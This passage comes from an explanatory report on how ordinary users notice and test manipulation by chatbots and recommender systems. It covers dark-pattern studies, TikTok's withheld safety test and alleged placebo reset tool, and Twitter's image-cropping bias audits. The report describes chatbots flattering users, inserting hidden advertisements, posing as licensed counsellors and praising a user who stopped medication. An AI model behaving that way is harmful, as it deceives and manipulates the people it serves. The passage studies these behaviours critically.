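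People would presumably look harder when choosing insurance than when buying a cheap book, because more is at stake. But a real advertiser would promote books that suited the reader, which would make the advertising harder to notice. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6 per cent rated advertising in chatbot answers as unacceptable and some feared that hidden advertisements would bias their choices without their knowing. Such a general worry would not necessarily have helped the book buyers, who needed to recognise one particular recommendation as an advertisement while they were shopping.

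### When people see a clean version too

Shi and colleagues, whose definition of chatbot dark patterns includes unintended ones, found a far higher rate. They identified eleven patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents, and wrote a short scenario for each pattern. Each scenario showed a user's message and two answers in random order, only one of which contained the pattern. In one, a user asks what colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative answer adds a list of products with prices. In another, a user says he has stopped taking his medication, and the chatbot congratulates him on his courage.

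The participants were 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. In video interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers showed them all eleven pairs of answers. For each pair, they asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying that one of the two contained a dark pattern. If a participant saw nothing, the interviewer explained the pattern before going on.

That gave 374 comparisons (34 people × 11 pairs), and participants recognised the pattern in 310 of them, or 82.9 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the pattern:

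- 91 per cent for brand favouritism, and the same for simulated emotional or sexual intimacy
- 85 per cent for simulated authority, in which a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor
- 56 per cent for padding, meaning needlessly long answers
- 50 per cent for excessive flattery
- 44 per cent for opaque sources, such as a summary of a paywalled article with no account of where the text came from

The overall figure may be too high. The paper also gives an average of roughly 7.5 out of 11 patterns per person (68 per cent), and it gives the number of people who recognised flattery as 17 in one place and 25 in another. The larger counts may include people who saw the pattern only after the interviewer had explained it. The order of the patterns is more reliable than the overall figure.

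People noticed manipulation when it broke a rule they already held, such as with a false professional licence or an intrusive personal question. They also noticed it when it seemed to serve an agenda, as with an unwanted product list, and some noticed padding because it wasted their time. But several participants read flattery as ordinary politeness and padded answers as thorough, and some who were concentrating on the user's task didn't look at how the answer was phrased. Others noticed something odd but doubted their own judgement. One found a chatbot's personal question uncomfortable but did not call it manipulative.

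Participants rated their own understanding of AI from 1 to 5, and the ratings had no consistent relationship with how many patterns they recognised, although two people with low ratings did take doubtful answers as fact. This is weak evidence that knowledge does not help, because the study had only 34 participants, many of them students of computing or statistics, and relied on their self-assessments. Previous experience of the same trick seemed to help more. One woman spotted invented references because ChatGPT had given her some before, and another participant distrusted the product list after getting unrequested Amazon links.

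Some participants recognised a pattern but did not object to it. In 57 of the 310 cases, participants preferred the manipulative answer. Only one of 31 people preferred the answer with the product list, but eight of 25 preferred the flattery and ten of 19 preferred the summary with opaque sources. One participant described flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". People who feel this way are unlikely to report anything, so a count of complaints would miss them as well as the people who noticed nothing.

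Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people thought a user taken in by flattery was responsible. Users who blame themselves have less reason to complain to the company.

### Why the question matters so much

The studies are most comparable on product promotion. About 91 per cent of the people Shi's team interviewed recognised it, but only 22 per cent of the book buyers reported any bias from a chatbot that was selling to them.

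Part of the gap comes from differences between the situations. Someone who asks about light bulbs and gets a shopping list can see that the list is out of place, while someone who asks a shop's chatbot for a book expects a recommendation. The interviewees were also reading another person's conversation, with nothing to buy and no answer they needed, and it is easier to notice flattery when it is aimed at a stranger.

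A direct question about manipulation also prompts people to suspect it. Ordinary users have to think of that explanation themselves, even when an answer may look perfectly good. Shi's participants heard the question eleven times, and the interviewer explained each pattern they missed, so they had some practice by the later scenarios. The book buyers heard it once, after the conversation was over, and had to rely on memory.

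People can find evidence of manipulation by comparing an answer with the clean version. Much of the steering in the bookshop scenario lay in what the chatbot left out about the other books, and an omission is hard to see without an answer that includes the missing part. In the medication scenario, one participant first found the praise "heart-warming". After reading the other answer, which advised talking to a doctor, she wondered whether stopping the medication might be wrong and felt deceived by the first answer. Another participant said the flattery would have "subtly influenced" her if nobody had pointed it out.

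A high recognition rate can also reflect general suspicion. Every pair in the interviews contained a manipulative answer, so a person who distrusted all chatbots and objected to each one would have scored eleven out of eleven. A fair test of skill would include pairs of harmless answers and count how often people objected to them. Sabour's neutral agents are the closest to such a test. Almost nobody accused them of manipulation, but the researchers had not asked participants about it.

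None of the three studies tried different questions on the same manipulation, so the share of the gap due to the asking remains uncertain. The bookshop gives a hint, since a warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score. For everyday use the lower figures are the better guide. A person at home normally gets one answer to her question, with no interviewer beside her and no honest version to hold it against. (Tools that warn users during a chat would change that, and come up later.)

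### Differences that no single user could see

In all three experiments, an attentive person had some chance of catching the manipulation because the evidence was in the text on the screen. Companies can also change a system in ways that leave no such evidence for any one user, as TikTok did in two sets of tests that became public in 2026.

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop users' feeds filling up with harmful material. According to The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026), the company kept about 10 per cent of American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. This was a "backtest", a kind of A/B test in which a company releases a change but withholds it from some users to measure its effect. TikTok wanted to know, among other things, whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

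The account rests on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023, which Bloomberg obtained although a court had sealed it. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the document describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily use and other core metrics. The document concerns Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York whom TikTok's system randomly placed in the group without the safeguard in January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok's staff reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73 per cent had themes the platform allowed, such as sadness or personal struggles, and almost 10 per cent broke its rules. The document states that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design", but it cannot show what would have happened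 if they had.

Neither he nor his family could find out which group he was in. Feeds differ from person to person, so a darker feed than a friend's would have looked like ordinary personalisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguard cut gloomy videos from 12 in every 100 to 8 on average, while individual feeds ranged from none to 40. A user who saw 12 could not tell whether she had the safeguard, but TikTok knew who was in each group and could compare averages over millions of people. Because the groups were chosen at random, those affected also had no visible trait in common, such as their politics or the subject of their videos, on which to base a theory.

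Public information would have misled users further. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar, potentially harmful videos, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal note in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to the company's executives. It did not disclose that it was withholding this protection from about a tenth of its American users. Even a former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there at the time, told Bloomberg he had not known of the test.

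Withholding a change from some users is a standard way to test it, and the former safety leader did not object to A/B tests in general. According to The Next Web, he thought this control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok's own document recommended cutting the group to under 1 per cent and the test to seven days. The company calls the test routine and says it has since refined its methods. In a court filing quoted in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), it accepts that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denies that this made the platform less safe for those users.

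Whether the backtest was manipulation is debatable. TikTok hid a difference that mattered to people, but their feeds worked as before and it did not push them towards anything new. The second set of tests, if the allegations are true, fits the definition better because it involved a false impression. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), a Reuters report, describes an updated complaint against TikTok by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, which a judge had ordered unsealed. The complaint concerns "Algo Refresh", a tool for users who want to reset their recommendations and get away from unwanted or harmful videos.

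According to the complaint, TikTok gave thousands of people who turned on its feed-reset tool, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. They believed they had reset their feeds, but the feeds stayed the same. The company allegedly ran these "ghost" or placebo tests repeatedly in 2023, comparing these users with people who had the working version to learn how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

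TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims in court. Its spokesperson told Reuters that, "like most companies", it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in the real world. In that reply, the spokesperson defended testing in general but did not address why a user who asked for a reset should get a button that does nothing. No court has yet ruled on the allegation, and the quotations from the internal chat come from the side that is suing.

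A placebo control is in one respect harder to detect than a missing safeguard, because it gives people a reason to stop worrying. Dummy news-feed controls similarly left users happier in earlier experiments. A suspicious teenager could have pressed the button and watched for a change, but the result would have been hard to interpret. The complaint also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it would reset the algorithm. A user whose old videos came back could not easily have told whether she had the placebo, a real reset that had worn off, or a feed that had adapted to her habits again.

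City & State (2024) reported that New York's original lawsuit accused TikTok of misleading the public about how well the Refresh tool worked. The claim that some users had a dummy version first appeared in the complaint filed in August 2026, about three years after the alleged tests.

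## How do users test a suspicion, and what can such tests show?

Most tests that users run are simple experiments in which they change something and compare what they see before and after. For example, a user might reset her feed and watch whether the old videos come back. Such tests have exposed faults that companies' own checks missed, but they can also give striking results when a system has no fault.

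### Why users find what experts miss

Shen and colleagues based their account of everyday auditing on 15 cases, starting with well-known examples and searching news and social media for more. In one, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations in messages to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. In another, an entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although her credit score was higher and they filed joint tax returns. Some of the users were experts. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record. Shen and colleagues count this as an everyday audit because it began with an ordinary search.

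The researchers studied four cases in depth and identified four stages in a user audit. In the first, initiation, someone notices odd behaviour, usually while doing something else. In the second, awareness raising, that person tells others. Users then form hypotheses and test them. The last stage, remediation, may involve a change by the company, press coverage, a lawsuit or a workaround by users. An audit can return to an earlier stage or stop before the end.

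On the hotel site Booking.com, for example, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. They complained in their hotel reviews, because the site gave them nowhere else to tell other guests. They also tried different combinations of marks to see how low the score would go, and some adjusted their marks to bring the score closer to what they meant. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the complaints probably contributed to these changes.

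The paper gives several reasons why experts often don't find such faults before users do. Auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm or to know where to look for it. Some faults appear only in social situations that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, or when people use a product in ways its makers did not foresee. In one case, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for images. After the launch, users discovered that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

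This argument is convincing about what users can find, but the 15 cases cannot show how often users succeed. The cases came from a search of the news, which rarely covers people who test a suspicion and find nothing.

### Where people look

To watch the process from the start, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful results. Each spent about an hour on Google Images, thinking aloud. They began with set tasks, such as finding a picture of a librarian, a wedding or a "thug", and then chose their own searches. Afterward, 22 of them kept a diary for 14 days and sent in 160 reports of possible bias, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Small groups then discussed a selection of the reports in four workshops.

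Personal experience strongly influenced what people noticed. A participant who described herself as plus-size saw that a search for "group of people" returned few larger bodies. An Indian participant said the wedding pictures did not look like weddings in India. Others drew on a partner's experiences or on a film. Of the 23 participants, 17 referred to such experiences. This supports the argument that a small team of experts will miss some problems, but a group of users will miss some too. For example, nobody who described themselves as very conservative volunteered, so the study may have missed results that such people would have found objectionable.

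Experience also led people to expect certain results, and sometimes they saw what they expected. DeVos and colleagues describe participants who searched for a term because they anticipated a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right. People also disagreed about what counted as evidence. One or two pictures of an under-represented group persuaded some participants that the results were diverse and others that they were skewed. Ten people said they found it hard to tell whether a bias existed.

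The 160 reports are leads rather than confirmed faults. Only 77 of them both described a harm and connected it with an algorithm. The researchers also asked for uncertain cases and paid $5 for each report, up to $30, so participants had a reason to send something in.

### Five common tests

Users can support some complaints with a single screenshot. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", users objected that it should never do so, regardless of how often the label appeared on other pictures. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing. In comparison-based auditing, the user has to show a pattern. Sweeney, for example, had to search for many names before she could say that names associated with Black people brought up more arrest advertisements. Most suspicions of steering also need comparison, because a single buried video or flattering answer has many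 possible causes. Users commonly make these comparisons in five ways.

A user can test a suspicion with a new account, which has none of her history. If it gets the same results on the same phone, her past behaviour probably did not cause them, and neither did a penalty on her main account. If the results differ, personalisation is the most likely reason, but the company may have put the two accounts in different groups of an A/B test. Creators use second accounts to check for shadowbans by searching for their own posts. If they find a post, the platform has not hidden it from search, but could still be keeping it out of recommendations.

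**Checking a friend's phone** is the quickest way to find out whether a problem affects only one person. If the friend sees the same thing, the user can rule out a fault in her own phone and most explanations that depend on her personal data. A different result is much harder to interpret, because the friend has a different history, location and device, and perhaps a different version of the app. People in one of DeVos's workshops had this problem with a report that YouTube kept recommending videos by and for men to someone learning game design. They wanted to know the person's age, gender and search history, and whether the browser had been in private mode.

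A user can change one word or image and keep everything else the same, which rules out her account, location and device as causes of any difference in the results. One of DeVos's participants searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to compare the people in the pictures. But one change often brings others with it. A journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, gave Google's image-recognition service two photographs of people holding the same kind of thermometer. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reports that the service identified the object as a small telescope in the white person's hand and as a gun in the Black person's. That is alarming, but two photographs can also differ in lighting, angle and grip, so it would take many pairs to show that skin colour made the difference.

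Users can **repeat a query** to see whether an odd answer was a one-off, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Repetition does not rule out a lasting cause, such as the user's history. It also can't show whether a system is biased if the system always treats the same input the same way, because the results will match either way.

A user can compare a suspicious result with one from a rival company's product. If the two match, a scheme by one company becomes less likely, and the cause may be something the systems share, such as similar training data. If they differ, the user learns that the first company's result was not inevitable, but not whether the company intended it or which product is closer to being fair. Both may be biased in different directions.

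### The Twitter cropping case

In September 2020, thousands of Twitter users publicly ran or discussed versions of these tests. They suspected racial bias rather than steering, but the tests follow the same logic, and Twitter later measured the effect itself.

Twitter had used software since 2018 to crop large pictures for previews. A model trained on records of where people look gave each part of a picture a "saliency" score, an estimate of how likely it was to draw the eye. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. If two faces were too far apart to fit in the preview, it showed the one with the higher score, even if the difference was small.

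The audit began by accident when Colin Madland, a white Canadian researcher, was tweeting about Zoom's failure to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a screenshot of the two of them, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture to swap their positions, but the preview still showed only him.

The programmer Tony Arcieri then made long, thin pictures with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other and white space between them. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the colours of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so Arcieri swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the colours of the whole picture. By 21 September, more than 76,000 people had retweeted the experiment, according to PetaPixel's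 *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

Other users tried different backgrounds, contrast levels, cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained in the discussion that the software did not use face recognition. The tests gave mixed results. Höppner reports that when the German broadcaster DW paired the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, and then the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, the preview showed the Black man both times.

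Twitter first responded by apologising, saying that it had tested the software for bias before using it but had not gone far enough, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*. On 1 October, it described the test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Staff had joined two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face had the highest saliency score. They did this 200 times for each comparison, such as white and Black faces or men and women, and found no racial or gender bias. The company admitted that it should have published the method at the time so that others could repeat it.

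The size of that test matters. For results near 50 per cent, a rule of thumb gives the range within which chance alone will keep about 19 tests in 20:

Margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of trials)

With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a fair system could easily choose white faces in 43 to 57 per cent of them. If the software really chose white faces 54 per cent of the time, a test of this size would miss the bias about four times in five.

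Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) drew random pairs from photographs of celebrities, with 10,000 pairs for each comparison, which cut the margin of error to one point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the main results as differences from an even split. The software favoured white people over Black people by 4 points, so it chose the white person about 54 per cent of the time. It favoured white women over Black women by 7 points, white men over Black men by 2, and women over men by 8.

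The users had found a real bias, but on average it was far smaller than the McConnell pictures suggested. Because the software always cropped a given picture the same way, Arcieri's variations thoroughly tested one pair of photographs. They ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for McConnell's success, but could not show what would happen to other pairs.

Outsiders who tested more pairs got conflicting results. Vinay Prabhu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, posted 92 pairs of standardised portraits within hours of the first complaints. *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* (Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner) describes how three students in Bern repeated the exercise with computer-generated faces in January 2021. Prabhu later worked with Whaley and Birhane on a larger audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, which copied the long, thin shape of Arcieri's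 pictures.

| Test | Pairs | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, before launch | 200 per comparison | Two faces joined | No racial bias found |
| Prabhu alone, 2020 | 92 | Standardised portraits | Darker face chosen 52 times |
| Hug and colleagues, 2021 | 30 | Computer-generated faces | Lighter face 14 times, darker face 14 times, 2 inconsistent |
| Yee and colleagues, 2021 | 10,000 per comparison | Celebrity photographs | White person chosen about 54% of the time |
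| Prabhu and colleagues | 500 per comparison | Standardised portraits in the long format | White woman chosen over Black woman 409 times, white man over Black man 294 times |

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. A fair system would produce a split at least as uneven as Prabhu's 52 to 40 about a quarter of the time. The students tested 30 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so they could not have told a fair system from the one Yee's team measured. They suggested that Twitter had fixed the problem, but Twitter did not begin testing a replacement until March.

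The measured bias also depended on which pictures people used, so there was no single answer to how biased the software was. Prabhu's two tests used the same database of portraits, but the long format produced a strong preference for white women that was absent from his first test. Yee and colleagues suspect that the software favoured high contrast, which would help light skin against the dark backgrounds common in celebrity photographs, but they call this explanation speculative. When they scored each photograph separately before comparing the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes in lighting, background or picture shape could greatly change the results, and warned that a company could exploit this to get whatever answer it wanted.

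Rival products showed that Twitter's preference was not inevitable, but they had strong preferences of their own, so they did not provide a neutral standard either. Given Arcieri's picture, Google's cropping software would have chosen Obama, while Apple's model focused on McConnell's red tie. In the larger test, Apple's model chose Black men over white men in 363 of 500 pairs.

Users also suspected that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. In 2019 someone noticed that the preview of a news site's picture of two women and two men cut off both women's heads. Yee's team checked 100 pictures of each sex and found no more than three in each group cropped away from the head, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu's team tested the kind of picture users had complained about, full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events in front of walls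 of logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 of 336 to focus on the body. Logos and accessories seem to have drawn the crop downwards, and the sample contained no men, so it cannot show that the software treated women worse. But users had noticed a failure, common in such pictures, that the company's general sample missed, as Shen's account of expert blind spots would predict.

In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary-sized photographs in full to all users of its phone apps, saying that cropping was a decision "best made by people". That August it offered prizes to outsiders who found further faults in the old cropping software. Entrants reported that the software cropped out elderly and disabled people, and that it gave faces higher scores when filters made them look slimmer, younger or lighter, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*.

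### Ten picks each and a thousand testers

The bias in this case was real, but the same posts could have looked convincing without it. Suppose a cropping tool picks one of two faces at random, and a user who predicts that it will favour the lighter face tries ten different pairs. The ten picks can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight picks of the lighter face, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance that the tool picks the lighter face at least eight times is therefore 56 in 1,024, or 5.5 per cent.

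For one person, eight out of ten is fairly good evidence of bias. But if 1,000 people run the same test on the same fair tool, about 55 of them will get eight or more, and one will probably get ten. If only those 55 post their results, readers will see what look like 55 independent demonstrations of a bias that does not exist.

A large number of striking posts is weak evidence unless readers know how many dull results went unposted. Nobody knows how many people tried a pair of faces in September 2020, saw nothing interesting and said nothing. The posts still affected how Gizmodo reported Prabhu's test of 92 pairs. It treated the result as a surprise, given "the sheer volume of evidence to the contrary" from informal experiments.

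Users can distinguish a strong bias from luck with little effort by repeating the test, provided they choose new pairs. If the 55 lucky testers each tried ten more, only about three would get eight or more again. If the tool chose the lighter face 80 per cent of the time, about two thirds of testers would get eight or more in any new round. Ten picks are far too few, however, for one user to detect a bias as small as 54 per cent.

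Predicting which face a tool will favour keeps a user from counting a striking result in either direction as a finding. A user who would have posted eight picks for either face doubles her chance of a striking result from a fair tool, to 10.9 per cent, and 1,000 such users would produce about 109 false findings. A prediction can also count against a theory. If Twitter's software favoured red, Obama should have appeared once he wore the red tie, and when he did not, users had a reason to drop the idea.

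A control is a comparison without the suspected cause. If a tester pairs two light-skinned faces and the algorithm selects the upper one nearly every time, position may explain her earlier results. The Bern students controlled for position by testing every pair in both orders, and for two pairs, the selection changed with the order. They also ran each pair three times. Other users could have compared pairs with matched backgrounds, or paired two photographs of the same person to see how much the picture itself mattered.

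Publishing null results, those that show no effect, would add the most, because it turns many weak tests into one strong test. If all 1,000 people posted their results, whatever they found, about 55 would report eight or more picks of the lighter face with a fair tool, and about 55 would report eight or more of the darker one. With a tool that picks the lighter face 54 per cent of the time, the numbers would be about 89 and 32. Readers who saw only the posts about lighter faces could not tell the two tools apart without knowing how many people had tried. If they saw every result, they could add up all 10,000 picks, as many as Twitter's researchers made for each comparison, and a 4-point bias would be clear.

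## How do people work out suspicions together?

Users rarely pool all their results, including those that show nothing unusual. More often, someone who suspects a platform asks a few people they trust whether the same thing has happened to them. If it has, a suspicion about one account becomes a claim about the platform, and other people can test, dispute or repeat that claim.

### Gossip among YouTube creators

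People who earn their living through a recommender system have good reason to share what they know and suspect about it. In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies they develop and share through informal talk. Bishop interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers, most of whom depended on YouTube for much of their income, and nine people in the surrounding industry, such as talent agents. Between 2015 and 2018, Bishop also followed more than 30 channels, each with at least 10,000 subscribers.

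Much of the talk among vloggers took place in private message groups and closed Facebook groups. A vlogger called Astrid said creators would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" The answers helped them decide whether a fall in views affected only their own channel or the whole platform. YouTube often made changes without announcing them, and vloggers told Bishop that asking the company was useless.

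Astrid's question works like checking a friend's phone, but a few replies of "me too" prove little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every creator has a bad week one week in five for ordinary reasons. In a group of 20 colleagues, about four will be having a bad week at any time, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. A creator who asks will therefore nearly always find someone else having a bad week. She learns more if everybody answers, including those whose week was good. Even if everyone reports a bad week, that shows only that they share a cause, which could be an outage like TikTok's in January 2026.

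Some creators gathered evidence from their audiences. Around the start of 2018, many believed YouTube had begun to filter the subscription inbox, a page that used to show viewers every new video from the channels they followed. Carly Rowena, a fitness and fashion vlogger, polled her Instagram followers on whether a recent video had appeared in theirs. The American vlogger Rachel Levin asked fans to tweet pictures of their inboxes from noon that day. She received 41 images, many irrelevant, while fans worked out among themselves what noon meant in their time zones. Levin's request was the better test because a picture from a set time does not depend on memory. YouTube never confirmed the change, but Bishop sees evidence of it in the fans' pictures.

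Gossip also influenced what people made. A vlogger called Melanie started with beauty videos because she had gathered from friends, and from other women's successful videos, that YouTube favoured the genre. Astrid, who mainly talked about books, occasionally made a beauty-style video because those got about five times as many views. We cannot tell from her numbers whether YouTube preferred beauty videos or viewers did. If enough creators act on the theory that YouTube does, newcomers will see more beauty videos succeeding, and the theory will look better supported.

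Not everyone could join these discussions. One London group for small channels wanted proof that applicants lived locally and posted regularly, and was more likely to admit people its members already knew. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, circulated a log of suspected platform changes to members, who paid between $75 and $500 a year. Restricted membership matters for accuracy because creators' experiences differed, and a closed group of successful creators might never hear about some of them. The vloggers who spoke well of the algorithm were often white and middle-class, while Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued publicly that YouTube's recommendations led viewers from one white creator to another. She could describe her experience but had no data to prove discrimination.

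*Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers by selling creators their theories of how YouTube distributes videos. Because they sell these theories, they have little reason to sound unsure of them.

### Shadowban folklore

Strangers on a public forum have less information to work with than colleagues do. Savolainen's doctoral dissertation, *Who is the algorithm?* (2023), discusses a study of Reddit threads about shadowbanning on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Savolainen calls what people exchanged there "algorithmic folklore", meaning informally shared experiences, beliefs and stories about algorithms that may conflict with official accounts.

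The users disagreed about what a shadowban was, how common it was, whether it was fair and whether it existed at all. Some thought that poor quality was why posts weren't recommended. Nobody could settle the argument because there was no normal level of reach to compare a post against. Savolainen had the same problem, gave up trying to establish what the platforms were doing, and studied the uncertainty instead.

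The threads were more useful as a record of how users experienced platform rules, which they described as opaque, constantly changing and inconsistently enforced. Some had tried hard to follow the rules and failed. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* reports survey research in which nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. These users were disproportionately male, conservative, Latino or not cisgender, so no single theory about whom platforms target would fit them all.

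### Who does what in a public audit

When a suspicion spreads beyond a forum, thousands of people may join in within days. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about four such cases. Two were the Twitter cropping tests and the complaints about Apple Card credit limits. The third was ImageNet Roulette, a 2019 art project that labelled people's photographs to expose the offensive categories in a well-known set of training images. The fourth was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white.

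The researchers coded 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, giving each tweet no more than one role.

| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: proposes an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence: reports a result or an experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: shares news or brings in others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
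| Context: adds social or technical background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation: reacts with anger, shock or jokes | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The table has no separate row for disputes. Rival explanations count as hypotheses, contrary results as evidence, and criticism of the audit as context. The "evidence" label is also applied loosely, since many Portrait AI users were showing off a picture rather than testing anything. In the Apple Card case, only about seven of 2,408 tweets offered an explanation. The classifier mislabelled about one tweet in eight, so such small counts are imprecise, but most people were clearly passing on news.

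Posting was spread across many people. Between 86 and 94 per cent of participants in each case posted only once, and in the cropping case those single tweets made up about 84 per cent of the total. Attention was much more concentrated. Most of the ten accounts that drew the most likes and retweets in each case had over 1,000 followers. In three of the cases, only one of the ten most active accounts was also among the ten most widely shared. The most active account in the Apple Card case was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news outlets.

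Li and colleagues argue that the brief, angry tweets mattered because they drew in journalists and officials. New York's financial regulator announced an inquiry two days after the first Apple Card complaint. Portrait AI attracted no celebrities and little press, and by the time of the study its developer had only added an apology to the app's description. The contrast is suggestive, but four prominent cases cannot show that outrage caused the response, and the researchers did not look for cases where outrage achieved nothing.

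Talking can help people even when no company responds. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, collected 96 documented cases of people responding to algorithmic harm. They argue that sharing experiences can help those affected see how widespread a problem is, decide what to do and gain legitimacy. Some groups went on to act together. For example, Uber and Lyft drivers who thought the companies' algorithms set fares too low switched off their apps together to feign a shortage of drivers, and fares rose.

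### Fan clubs that act on their theories

Pop fans in China do this kind of work every day. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent 2021 to 2023 following 43 "core fans", who organised 12 large fan clubs, and interviewed 15 ordinary members. Two of the researchers joined the clubs' activities, and core fans occasionally adopted their suggestions. The fans wanted to make their idols more visible, partly because they believed brands check social media numbers before choosing whom to hire.

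Core fans call the first step "decoding". They collect other fan clubs' tutorials, combine the parts that seem plausible, try them out and watch whether their idol's comments or topics rise. They then write a simple tutorial for their members, usually as an image. Organisers estimate that about 10 per cent of a club's followers take part in daily tasks such as liking and sharing, and 3 to 5 per cent in complicated ones. Up to 20 per cent take part around a major event.

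Some of the theories are detailed. On the social network Weibo, fans believe that long chains of replies lift a comment only if the people replying have paid membership and "die-hard fan" status, which requires interacting with an account on at least five of the past 30 days. They think replies from anyone else may look like bot activity and push the comment down. Small, disciplined clubs therefore let only qualified members use the tactic, while organisers of larger fanbases tell everyone to avoid it.

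The testing is often weak. One organiser heard from a fan who worked at Weibo's parent company that interacting with the top posts in a topic would help it to trend. She wrote a tutorial, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the method worked. But she had no comparison, and a topic with so many fans behind it might have trended anyway. In another case, fans did notice that a rumoured rule failed. The rumour was that a video needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours, along with enough likes and comments, to reach the trending list on the video site Bilibili. Some videos reached the list with fewer plays, and others had more but didn't reach it, so one organiser concluded that nobody knew the rule.

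Collective action can work even when users' theory about the algorithm is wrong. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model users who boost posts they think a platform is suppressing. The recommender in their model infers each person's tastes from limited data about similar people and keeps only the strongest patterns. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, a number that grows as more people share a taste or express it more strongly. If few people like a niche book, their pattern falls below the cut-off and the system offers them bestsellers. When enough mainstream readers also engage with the book, the pattern rises above the cut-off and the book's fans start to see it. If the mainstream readers engage too much, the system classifies them as niche fans too.

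In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such boosting improved recommendations for niche readers with little loss of overall accuracy, even though nobody in the model had decided to hide niche books. So if a group boosts a creator's posts and they spread, this does not show that the platform was suppressing her. The tactic may be common, since 32 of 100 users in the researchers' survey had tried to influence other people's feeds.

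### How talk spreads mistakes

A claim seems stronger each time someone hears it, even if every version comes from one source. In a Twitter exchange that Bishop records, one vlogger worried that she was posting too many videos. Another reassured her, citing "something in the YouTube playbook", that the algorithm rewarded 15 minutes of video a week. Both had large followings, so the rule could have spread quickly, and a creator who heard it from several colleagues could have taken their agreement as confirmation. Fan clubs run the same risk when they base their tutorials on one another's, because two tutorials that agree may both draw on the same earlier one.

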